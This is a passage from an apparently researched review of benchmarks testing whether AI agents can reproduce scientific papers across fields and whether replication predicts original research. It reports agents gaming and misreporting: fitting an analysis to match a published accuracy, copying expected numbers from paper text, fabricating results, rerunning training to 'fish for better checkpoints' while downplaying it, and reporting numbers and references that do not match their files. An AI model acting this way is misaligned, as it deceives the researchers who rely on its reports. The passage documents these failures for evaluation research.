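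Missing a real error also does harm. A 2025 paper, also titled *Position*, argues that flawed papers waste the time of researchers who build on them, and calls for conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Such a track could require evidence that others can check directly, such as a counterexample to a theorem or a line of code that contradicts a formula. This evidence shows the error even if the agent that found it often fails on other papers. A failed run alone doesn't show that a paper is wrong, so a conference could publish it as "not reproduced", with the logs, and ask the authors to respond before anyone calls the result false.

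## Replication tests in other sciences

Agents might reproduce machine learning papers because they are good at research in general, or because they learned a lot of machine learning code in training. Tests in other sciences help distinguish these explanations, because the papers, the software and often the programming languages differ.

Three tests in social science differ in how much they give the agent. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) provides the original study's code and data. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) provides the data and a description of the methods. In *ReplicatorBench*, agents must find new data and test a paper's claim on it. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) and *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cover physics, and *Can Coding Agents Reproduce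 Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers computational materials science.

| Test | What the agent receives | Criterion | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Code and data from 54 papers | Correct answers on 221 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 93% |
| Kohler and colleagues | Data, methods and empty results tables from 48 papers | Regression coefficients within 2% of the published ones | GPT-5.4, 43% |
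| *ReplicatorBench* | 39 papers with one claim each, and new data after a search | Same verdict on the claim as human replicators | GPT-5, 77% |
| Huang and colleagues | 85 claims from ten papers, some with code or data | At least 4 out of 5 from an LLM judge | Claude Opus 4.6, 53% |
| *PRBench* | 30 physics papers, without code | Weighted score for method, code, data and completeness | GPT-5.3-Codex, 34% |
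| *Collider-Bench* | Four particle physics papers and public simulation software | Error no larger than the worst by a physicist working with an agent | GPT-5.5, met on average in 3 of 10 tasks |

### Rerunning social science code

Alizadeh and colleagues included only results that came out the same in three manual runs of the code, and added ten tasks that are impossible because data or code is missing. They removed names from the code but otherwise left it unchanged. Some of it relied on missing packages or on file paths from the original author's computer.

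Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code got around these problems every time. GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI gave no answer for 18% of the tasks and the right answer for 62%, even though the team had given it extra instructions for building a working script. Claude Code got every task right on 78% of the papers, and Codex CLI did so on 36%.

Claude did nearly as well in Stata and R, which are common in social science, as in Python, the main language of machine learning. It got 100% of the Python tasks right, 94% of the Stata tasks and 92% of the R tasks. This is good evidence that at least one agent is good at rerunning code from outside machine learning.

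Memory of the papers could also have helped the agents. Given only the anonymised files, Claude correctly named the title, authors, journal and year for 11% of the papers. The team also tested both agents on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench. Both reproduced every paper when the names were visible, but Claude reproduced only 81% and Codex 69% when the names were removed. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the agents had been retrieving answers instead of computing them. But the share of tasks Codex left unanswered also rose from zero to 17%, so removing the names may have removed information it needed to run the code.

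### Working without the code

In the test by Kohler and colleagues, a language model reads each paper and writes a description of its methods without any results. An agent gets this description, the data and the paper's tables with the numbers removed. It writes a Python program to fill in each table, and an ordinary program compares every number with the original, so the scores do not depend on an LLM judge. The papers come from economics and political science, and human checkers had already reproduced all of them from the authors' code.

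Most of the numbers of interest are regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing is related to another. GPT-5.4, in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced. Always guessing "positive" would have been right for 68%. More than 80% of its coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. This is a lenient standard because the intervals allow for chance differences between samples, while the agent used the same sample as the original study, so a faithful analysis should give almost exactly the same number.

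By the stricter standard, 43% of GPT-5.4's coefficients were within 2% of the original. It also left out about 19% of the coefficients. Counting those as failures lowers the share with the correct sign from 91% to 74% and the share within 2% from 43% to about 35%.

Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code was tested in both studies. It got 93% of the tasks right with the code, but only 34% of the coefficients it produced without the code were accurate to within 2%. The two studies used different papers and questions, so the size of this drop is uncertain. Faulty papers are unlikely to explain most of it, because both teams relied on results that people had already reproduced.

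Huang and colleagues found that agents succeeded 37% to 71% of the time when a claim came with the custom code, trained models or data it depended on. For claims in the same benchmark that required rebuilding the procedure mainly from the paper, every agent except Claude Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded. The two groups contain different claims, so differences in the science may explain some of the gap. For a third group, agents were given the finished simulation outputs and only had to analyse them, but they succeeded just 36% to 45% of the time.

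*ReplicatorBench* has the cleanest comparison, because GPT-5 tried to replicate the same claims with and without code. Without code, GPT-5 agreed with the human replicators less often, but it wrote better plans because it spent more time exploring the data before deciding what to do. Missing code therefore makes replication harder in social science and probably in materials science, as it does in machine learning.

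### Finding new data

Testing a claim on new data is closer to what the National Academies call replicability than any task in the machine learning benchmarks. In *ReplicatorBench*, agents search the web for data to test 19 of the 39 claims. GPT-5 found at least one required source for 12 of those 19 claims and every required source for three.

The benchmark then supplies the correct data for the later stages, so GPT-5's 77% rate of correct verdicts does not measure how well it searches for data. An agent that relied on its own search would have had complete data for only three claims. The verdicts are still informative, because 20 of the claims held up when people tested them and 19 did not, so an agent that called every claim sound would score 51%.

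### Physics from the paper alone

Experts reproduced every *PRBench* task before agents attempted it, so the low scores are not due to impossible tasks. The overall score gives 60% of the weight to data accuracy, 30% to code, and 5% each to understanding the method and delivering all the required files. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78% for understanding, 43% for code and 21% for data. Its overall score was 34%, with about 8.5 of those points coming from understanding the method and delivering the files. No agent scored above 90% on all four parts of any task.

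In *Collider-Bench*, the agent simulates collisions at the Large Hadron Collider and predicts how many would pass a published search for new particles. Outsiders do not have the experiment's internal software, so the agent uses public approximations. The expected count in each range of energies or momenta is roughly:

count = amount of data × production rate × decay probability × share of simulated events that pass

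An agent can get the last term right and still be far off. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced the shape of the distribution with an average error of 0.04, but its error on the actual counts was 11.3, meaning it predicted about twelve times the correct number of events. Agents often chose the wrong production rate or failed to carry the right one through to the final result.

GPT-5.5's average error was within the benchmark's limit on three of the ten tasks, and Opus 4.7's on two. The limit is based on the results of a physicist supervising Opus 4.7. The comparison favours the physicist, who could check each result against the published counts and look for the cause of any discrepancy, while the agents working alone were not allowed to use those counts.

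### Mistakes that recur across fields

As in PaperBench and RECLAIM, some agents gave up early. One task in the materials science benchmark concerned an extra bromine atom moving through a crystal, but the supplied files described a missing atom. The agent noticed the difference and started writing a script to add the atom, but declared the task infeasible after less than nine minutes of the 72 hours allowed. Incomplete procedures were the most common problem for every agent in that study, affecting 47% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs and 66% of GPT-5.4's. These labels are approximate, because the judge and the experts often disagreed about why a run had failed.

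Agents also accepted wrong results from code that ran without errors. In one *PRBench* task, a missing step in a standard calculation moved a laser pulse outside the time window, so the output was almost zero. In a *ReplicatorBench* run, the agent fixed a crash by loading a file with nearly the right name, and the program then ran on the wrong data.

Knowing the published answer also let one agent adjust its analysis to match it. A materials paper reports that a model predicts an alloy's phases with about 89% accuracy within a certain temperature range. The agent did not know which of 35 inputs was the temperature, so it guessed an input and tried several ranges, then kept the combination that came closest to the published accuracy. It got 88.94% on the wrong subset of the data, and the judge counted this as a success.

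Alizadeh and colleagues gave two agents ten tasks whose results could not be reproduced. Without the paper, both agents always recognised this. When they also had the paper, Claude recognised it only 63% of the time and Codex 90%, because they sometimes took the expected number from the text. The team then told the agents to look for the defensible analysis closest to the published result. Codex's rate fell to 60%, while Claude's was 70%. The team considers the instruction harmful to both agents, but it compares Claude's 70% with the 100% from runs without the paper, and Claude did no worse than the 63% from runs with the paper.

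Agents also fabricated results in physics. In one *PRBench* task, the agent drew its figures from formulas with preset constants instead of using its simulation. The judge in *Collider-Bench* found fabricated results in 6% of 364 runs, most of them by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Difficulties that belong to a field

Every field has conventions that its papers leave out. Machine learning papers omit training settings, while papers that calculate the properties of materials from quantum mechanics seldom list every parameter or include the input files. An expert knows which values are reasonable. For one such calculation, an agent needed files describing bromine, caesium and lead atoms. The bromine file was version 1.4, so the agent looked for version 1.4 of the other two. That version did not exist for either, and the agent wrongly concluded that the files were unavailable.

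An agent familiar only with modern notation can misread older physics papers. In a task on the force between quarks, the agent read the letter k as a parameter common in current software, although the paper used it for something else. Social science papers may leave an arbitrary label unexplained. One dataset coded Democrats as 200, but the paper did not say so. Claude Code guessed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode guessed correctly.

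Kohler and colleagues attribute the largest share of discrepancies to papers that describe their code incompletely or incorrectly. GPT-5.4 traced the causes and was also one of the models tested, so the share assigned to each cause is uncertain. Better agents had fewer of these discrepancies because they guessed the missing details correctly more often.

Restricted data is a larger obstacle in social science, where privacy rules or commercial ownership can prevent sharing. About half of the claims in *ReplicatorBench* come from experiments. Replicating these requires recruiting new participants, which an agent cannot do from a command line, so the benchmark supplies the resulting data.

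Simulations can take as much computation as training a large model, but these benchmarks exclude many of the most demanding ones. Qiu and colleagues chose calculations that finish within a few hours. Some agents still ran out of memory because they stored huge tables of mostly zeros, which physicists normally store in a compact form. This mistake might have gone unnoticed on a computer with more memory.

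### Why the percentages cannot be compared

It is tempting to conclude from the best scores that social science is easy for agents and physics is hard. But the models, the criteria and the papers all changed between tests. Looking at the same agents across several tests removes one of these differences:

| Agent | Alizadeh and colleagues: correct tasks | Kohler and colleagues: coefficients within 2% | Huang and colleagues: successful claims | *PRBench*: average score |
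|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 93% | 34% | 53% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 62% | 32% | Not tested | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | Not tested | 38% | 23% | Not tested |

GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude at rebuilding social science analyses but less than half as well in materials science, which a single scale of general research skill would not predict. Results also depend on the scaffold. In the study by Kohler and colleagues, GPT-5.4 got 78% of signs right in mini-SWE-agent and 91% in OpenCode, where it used more than twice as many tokens.

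The criteria differ even more. GPT-5.3-Codex's 32% is a share of individual numbers, while its 34% is an average that includes credit for code and explanations. The samples are also narrow. The 85 materials science claims come from ten papers, several of them written by members of the team, and the ten collider tasks come from four papers.

All of these results predate the strongest models of late 2026, but the newer models tested on PaperBenchX, mainly in physics and engineering, also fully reproduced only a few of the tasks.

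### What other sciences add to the evidence on machine learning

Agents scored high on R and Stata code, which makes it less likely that they succeed at rerunning machine learning code only because they know the field. They also failed to check rebuilt methods in physics and materials science, so this failure is less likely to be caused by something specific to machine learning papers. Someone choosing an agent for machine learning research could reasonably treat poor checking as a general weakness and look for it in the logs.

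Scores on these tests cannot show how well an agent would do on a machine learning paper. An agent that chooses the wrong production rate for a particle may lack physics knowledge that it would not need to train an image classifier. Success in social science is also limited evidence, because most of those analyses run quickly on fixed data, while a machine learning experiment may require days of training and give a different result each time. The fields do overlap, however, since some of the materials science claims are about machine learning models.

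A better comparison would give the same agents papers from several fields, with and without the code, and judge success by the same rule. The papers would need to require similar amounts of computing, and specialists in each field would have to attempt them under the same conditions. If an agent nearly matched the specialists in machine learning but fell far behind those in other fields, its skill would probably depend on knowing the field.

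## Does replication measure the ability to do original research?

OpenAI built PaperBench partly because a model that can rebuild recent papers might soon be able to do research of its own. Whether a score supports that conclusion is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The argument has three premises:

1. Replicating a paper uses most of the skills of research.
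2. Those skills are what limits an agent's original work.
3. An agent that replicates well will also do well when there is no published answer.

If all three are true, a high replication score indicates the ability to do original research. Starace and colleagues use reasoning like this when they treat replication as a sign of research autonomy. Wu objects in *InnovatorBench* that benchmarks often count reproducing known results as success, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent could propose a new method or architecture.

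Falck and colleagues give the best defence of the first premise. They describe a paper as a lossy compression of the research behind it, so anyone who replicates it has to guess what is missing and test those guesses. They consider this similar to the exploration in open-ended research. Their Replica tasks also require some inventiveness, because the agent must design an experiment that tests the paper's claim but is small enough to finish in an hour.

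### What a replicator knows in advance

The research in the invented paper on wrong labels involved choosing a problem, thinking of a signal that might reveal mislabelled images, and deciding which comparison would test it. The paper gives a replicator all of this, and also reports that the method works and that the accuracy should be about 78%. If the replicator's first run gets 71%, no better than ordinary training, it has reason to look for a bug. The original researchers could not have told from the same result whether they had a bug or a bad idea.

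The right response to a failed test depends on how likely the idea was to work in the first place. If the test never passes a bad idea, the chance that the idea works after a failure is:

p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

Here p is the chance, before the test, that the idea works, and m is the chance that the test misses a working idea because of a bug or too little data. For a replicator, p might be 95%. If the test misses half of all working ideas, the chance that the idea works is still 90% after a failure, so the replicator should keep debugging. For a researcher with a new idea, p might be 30%. The same failure lowers it to 18%, and it may be wise to try something else. But if the test used so little data that it misses 80% of working ideas, a failure lowers the chance only to 26%, and the researcher has learned very little.

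Replication benchmarks nearly always reward persistence, so they can't measure an agent's ability to judge when to abandon an idea. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with research questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the kind of data given to a model that works on tables. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with thousands of dollars of computing and API credit. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

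The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the human researchers', but the agents rejected promising ideas after testing them on small datasets. On the question about tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, and when they failed, it concluded that no such signal would help. On the question about personas, the agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex failed in similar ways.

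Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into early conclusions. Either way, the agents were weak at something that a replication task doesn't require them to do.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) covers many more papers in less depth. It compares 456 attempts by agents with the human research behind 152 papers presented as talks at ICLR, and finds that the agents often failed to reach the researchers' key decisions. This suggests that a paper gives an agent replicating it decisions that the agent often would not have made by itself. It doesn't prove that agents choose badly, because a different decision isn't necessarily a worse one.

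The gap between replication and research is smaller for incremental work. If the next step is to try a known method on new data, the research question is obvious and the result is easy to anticipate. Kirgis and colleagues say their findings may not apply to such research.

### Whether engineering is what holds research back

The agents in the Kirgis study read the literature, repaired their GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the scaffold, but the agents did the rest of the engineering. Stronger replication skills of this kind would not have resolved the reviewers' objections to either paper, which were about the choice of experiments, the reasoning and the writing.

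Engineering can still limit how fast people do research. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas, and most predicted that AI development would speed up significantly once models could solve the engineering tests that existed at the time.

How large that effect is depends on the rest of the work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the Kirgis team, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If agents make the engineering 100 times as fast and nothing else changes, then:

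overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of other work + share of engineering ÷ 100)

If an agent cut engineering time to almost nothing, a project that spends 60% of its time on engineering would go about 2.5 times as fast, and one that spends 90% would go about 9 times as fast. A high replication score could therefore be a warning of faster AI development even if the agent could never run a project alone. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement concerns this kind of help, while its "Critical" threshold requires the skills that replication leaves out.

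### Taking away the answer by degrees

The remaining premise is that an agent that replicates papers well will also do well on problems without a published answer. Several benchmarks help test this because they differ in how much of the original research they give the agent.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, started from a public competition to train a small language model, GPT-2, as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Each of the benchmark's 19 tasks gives the agent the program behind one record and asks it to match the next. The agent may also get hints about what changed. Its score is the share of the human improvement that it recovers:

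share recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent's program takes 9, the share is 50%. The table shows average results for o3-mini with the search scaffold that did best overall, except that the first row is an upper limit for all the agents tested:

| Hint | Share of the speed-up recovered |
|---|---|
| None | Under 20% |
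| Description in plain text | 17% |
| Short paper about the change | 25% |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the program) | 43% |
| All three | 46% |

The hint most like a replication task, a short paper, helped o3-mini much less than pseudocode did. This model evidently had difficulty turning a described idea into working code, as well as thinking of the idea. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. All four models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date.

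In a second experiment, o3-mini received all the hints but had to build on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human program instead, it recovered about 60% of the second speed-up. Research also builds on earlier results, but most replication benchmarks have the agent start each paper from scratch. An agent could do well on separate papers and still fail at a long project in which its errors accumulate.

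*EXP-Bench* (2025) withholds the paper from the agent. Its 461 tasks come from 51 influential AI papers. In each task, the agent gets a research question from one of the papers' experiments and has to design the experiment, run it and draw a conclusion. The agent no longer has a published result to aim for, but someone else has still chosen the question, and it is known to have an answer. The benchmark compares the agent's work with a solution based on the original paper, so a sound design that the original researchers did not use could lose credit.

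RExBench, also from 2025, asks agents to extend published research. Kirgis and colleagues describe it as a set of 12 extensions written by experts. For the invented paper, an extension might apply the new weighting method to text instead of images. The paper contains no result for that experiment, so the agent can't copy one or adjust its code until the number matches. But the expert has already decided what is worth trying, so the task tests the ability to carry out a new experiment more than the ability to think of one.

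In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took the code of five papers from 2025 conferences, deleted each paper's new method, and kept the data, the baselines and the scoring programs. The agent has to invent a method that beats the baselines, using one GPU for up to 24 hours. The team restored the deleted methods and got close to the published scores, which shows that the tasks are possible.

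An agent using GPT-5 beat the baselines in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful run also beat the method in the original paper, an ICML Spotlight. The agent was impatient, managed its time badly and put too much confidence in weak hypotheses. With so few runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. The result is better evidence that the agent was unreliable than that it was incapable of original work. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in their makers' own scaffolds, showed a similar gap between what they could sometimes do and what they did reliably.

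These scores are also out of date, since Claude Opus 5.5 has beaten the original code on more than half of the FrontierCS 2 tasks. Most of those tasks are outside machine learning and give quick feedback, so it is less clear how well the results apply to experiments that need days of training and give noisy results.

### InnovationEval: the same problem with and without the paper

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested newer models on slower experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from Epoch's InnovationEval benchmark, in which an agent must develop a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch compares the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000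 GPU-hours and no internet access.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved only 15%. The method also seems to have come from earlier work already in the model's knowledge. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

A lack of good ideas may not fully explain these results, because models also failed to match the published SDPO result when they had the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of all by starting from a partial version of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several negative experiments. In another run, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it also fell short of the published result.

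When Fable 5 had the paper, its task was close to replication, and it failed. So its failure without the paper doesn't prove that it lacked ideas. It might have thought of SDPO and been unable to make it work. This supports the view that replication skills still limit original research in machine learning. It also complicates the finding by Kirgis and colleagues that agents could do all the engineering, because an agent may be able to run every experiment it plans and still not get a difficult method to perform as it should.

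InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, so its percentages may reflect SDPO more than the ability of agents in general. Owen and Bye also stress how fast the models are improving, and expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

The agents' reports were harder to trust because there was no published number to check them against. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both repeated almost identical training runs so that a lucky one would make their method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), and its report mentioned them only in passing. A grader can compare an inflated replication result with the paper's, but in original research someone has to find the problem in the logs.

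### Choosing the question as well

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, gave agents only a broad topic, such as computer vision or operating system design. In their set-up, ResearchArena, the agent chooses a question, runs the experiments and writes a paper. The three agents were Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex, and Kimi K2.5 in its maker's scaffold, Kimi Code. Each wrote 39 papers, at an average cost of about $9.

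An automated reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude's an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR 2025. Scores fell when reviewing agents could also see the code and logs, and the team judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. They checked the papers by hand for three problems:

| Agent | Numbers or settings that did not match the agent's own files | Invented or incorrect references | Too few experiments |
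|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Replication benchmarks can detect the mismatches and the missing experiments, since RECLAIM's auditor looks for both. This supports the argument from replication, because an agent that reports its experiments falsely can't be trusted with a replication or a project of its own. However, Zhang and colleagues checked integrity instead of novelty because they considered novelty too subjective. Their finding that weak experiments were the main problem may partly reflect that choice. The study also provides little evidence about the quality of the agents' questions.

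More computing power did not help. When Codex used much faster hardware to repeat the eight topics that needed a GPU, its average score from the reviewing agents fell from 4.51 to 4.26. RECLAIM's agents also left most of their computing budget unused, so poor planning seems to hold agents back in both replication and original research. The models in ResearchArena date from early 2026, and newer ones might do better.

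### Necessary, sufficient or merely correlated

The ability to replicate papers might be necessary for original research, sufficient for it, or only correlated with the ability to do it.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues call reproduction a "necessary (but not sufficient)" skill for a research agent. Some of that skill is probably necessary in empirical machine learning, because a new method counts as an improvement only in comparison with older ones. An agent that can't get a baseline to work properly can't tell whether its own idea is any good. But a low score on a benchmark doesn't prove that the agent lacks the skill. The paper may have left out an essential detail, or the grader may pass only attempts that earn more than 90% of the credit.

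Mathematics shows that AI can contribute to some kinds of original research without good replication scores. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). Yet the best agent on PaperBenchX (October 2026) fully reproduced only 13 of 93 experiments.

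An AI system can therefore do original research well and still replicate papers poorly, while critics of replication benchmarks usually worry about the reverse. Mathematics may suit AI systems because a proof checker shows exactly which step fails, while a disappointing experiment could be due to the idea, the code or chance. A proof also doesn't depend on an unreported learning rate. These successes don't show that an agent can choose a research question, because both problems were already famous. Alpöge also describes guiding the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Still, these successes make it hard to maintain that AI systems can only repeat what people have already discovered.

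The ability to rerun released code is clearly not enough for original research. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1, but none of its 39 ResearchArena papers reached the standard of a leading conference. The evidence is less direct for reimplementation, because no agent has yet come close to a perfect score on a demanding benchmark such as PaperBenchX. An agent that did might still reject good ideas too early, as the agents in the Kirgis study did.

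A correlation between replication and research scores would be enough to make replication scores useful for forecasting. But newer models tend to score higher on almost every benchmark, so the two scores will rise together even if neither skill depends on the other. A better test would compare models released at about the same time to see whether those that replicate best also do the best original work. Training on replication tasks, as with Faraday, could also weaken the correlation by raising replication scores more than research scores.

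*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. Combining the designs of InnovationEval and the Kirgis study could provide better evidence. Evaluators could take a few dozen unpublished papers, which would rule out memorisation, and give each agent the full paper in one run, the question and the baselines in another, and only the question in a third. If the agents that did best with the full paper also did best with only the question, replication scores would be a reasonable substitute for the much more expensive tests of original research.
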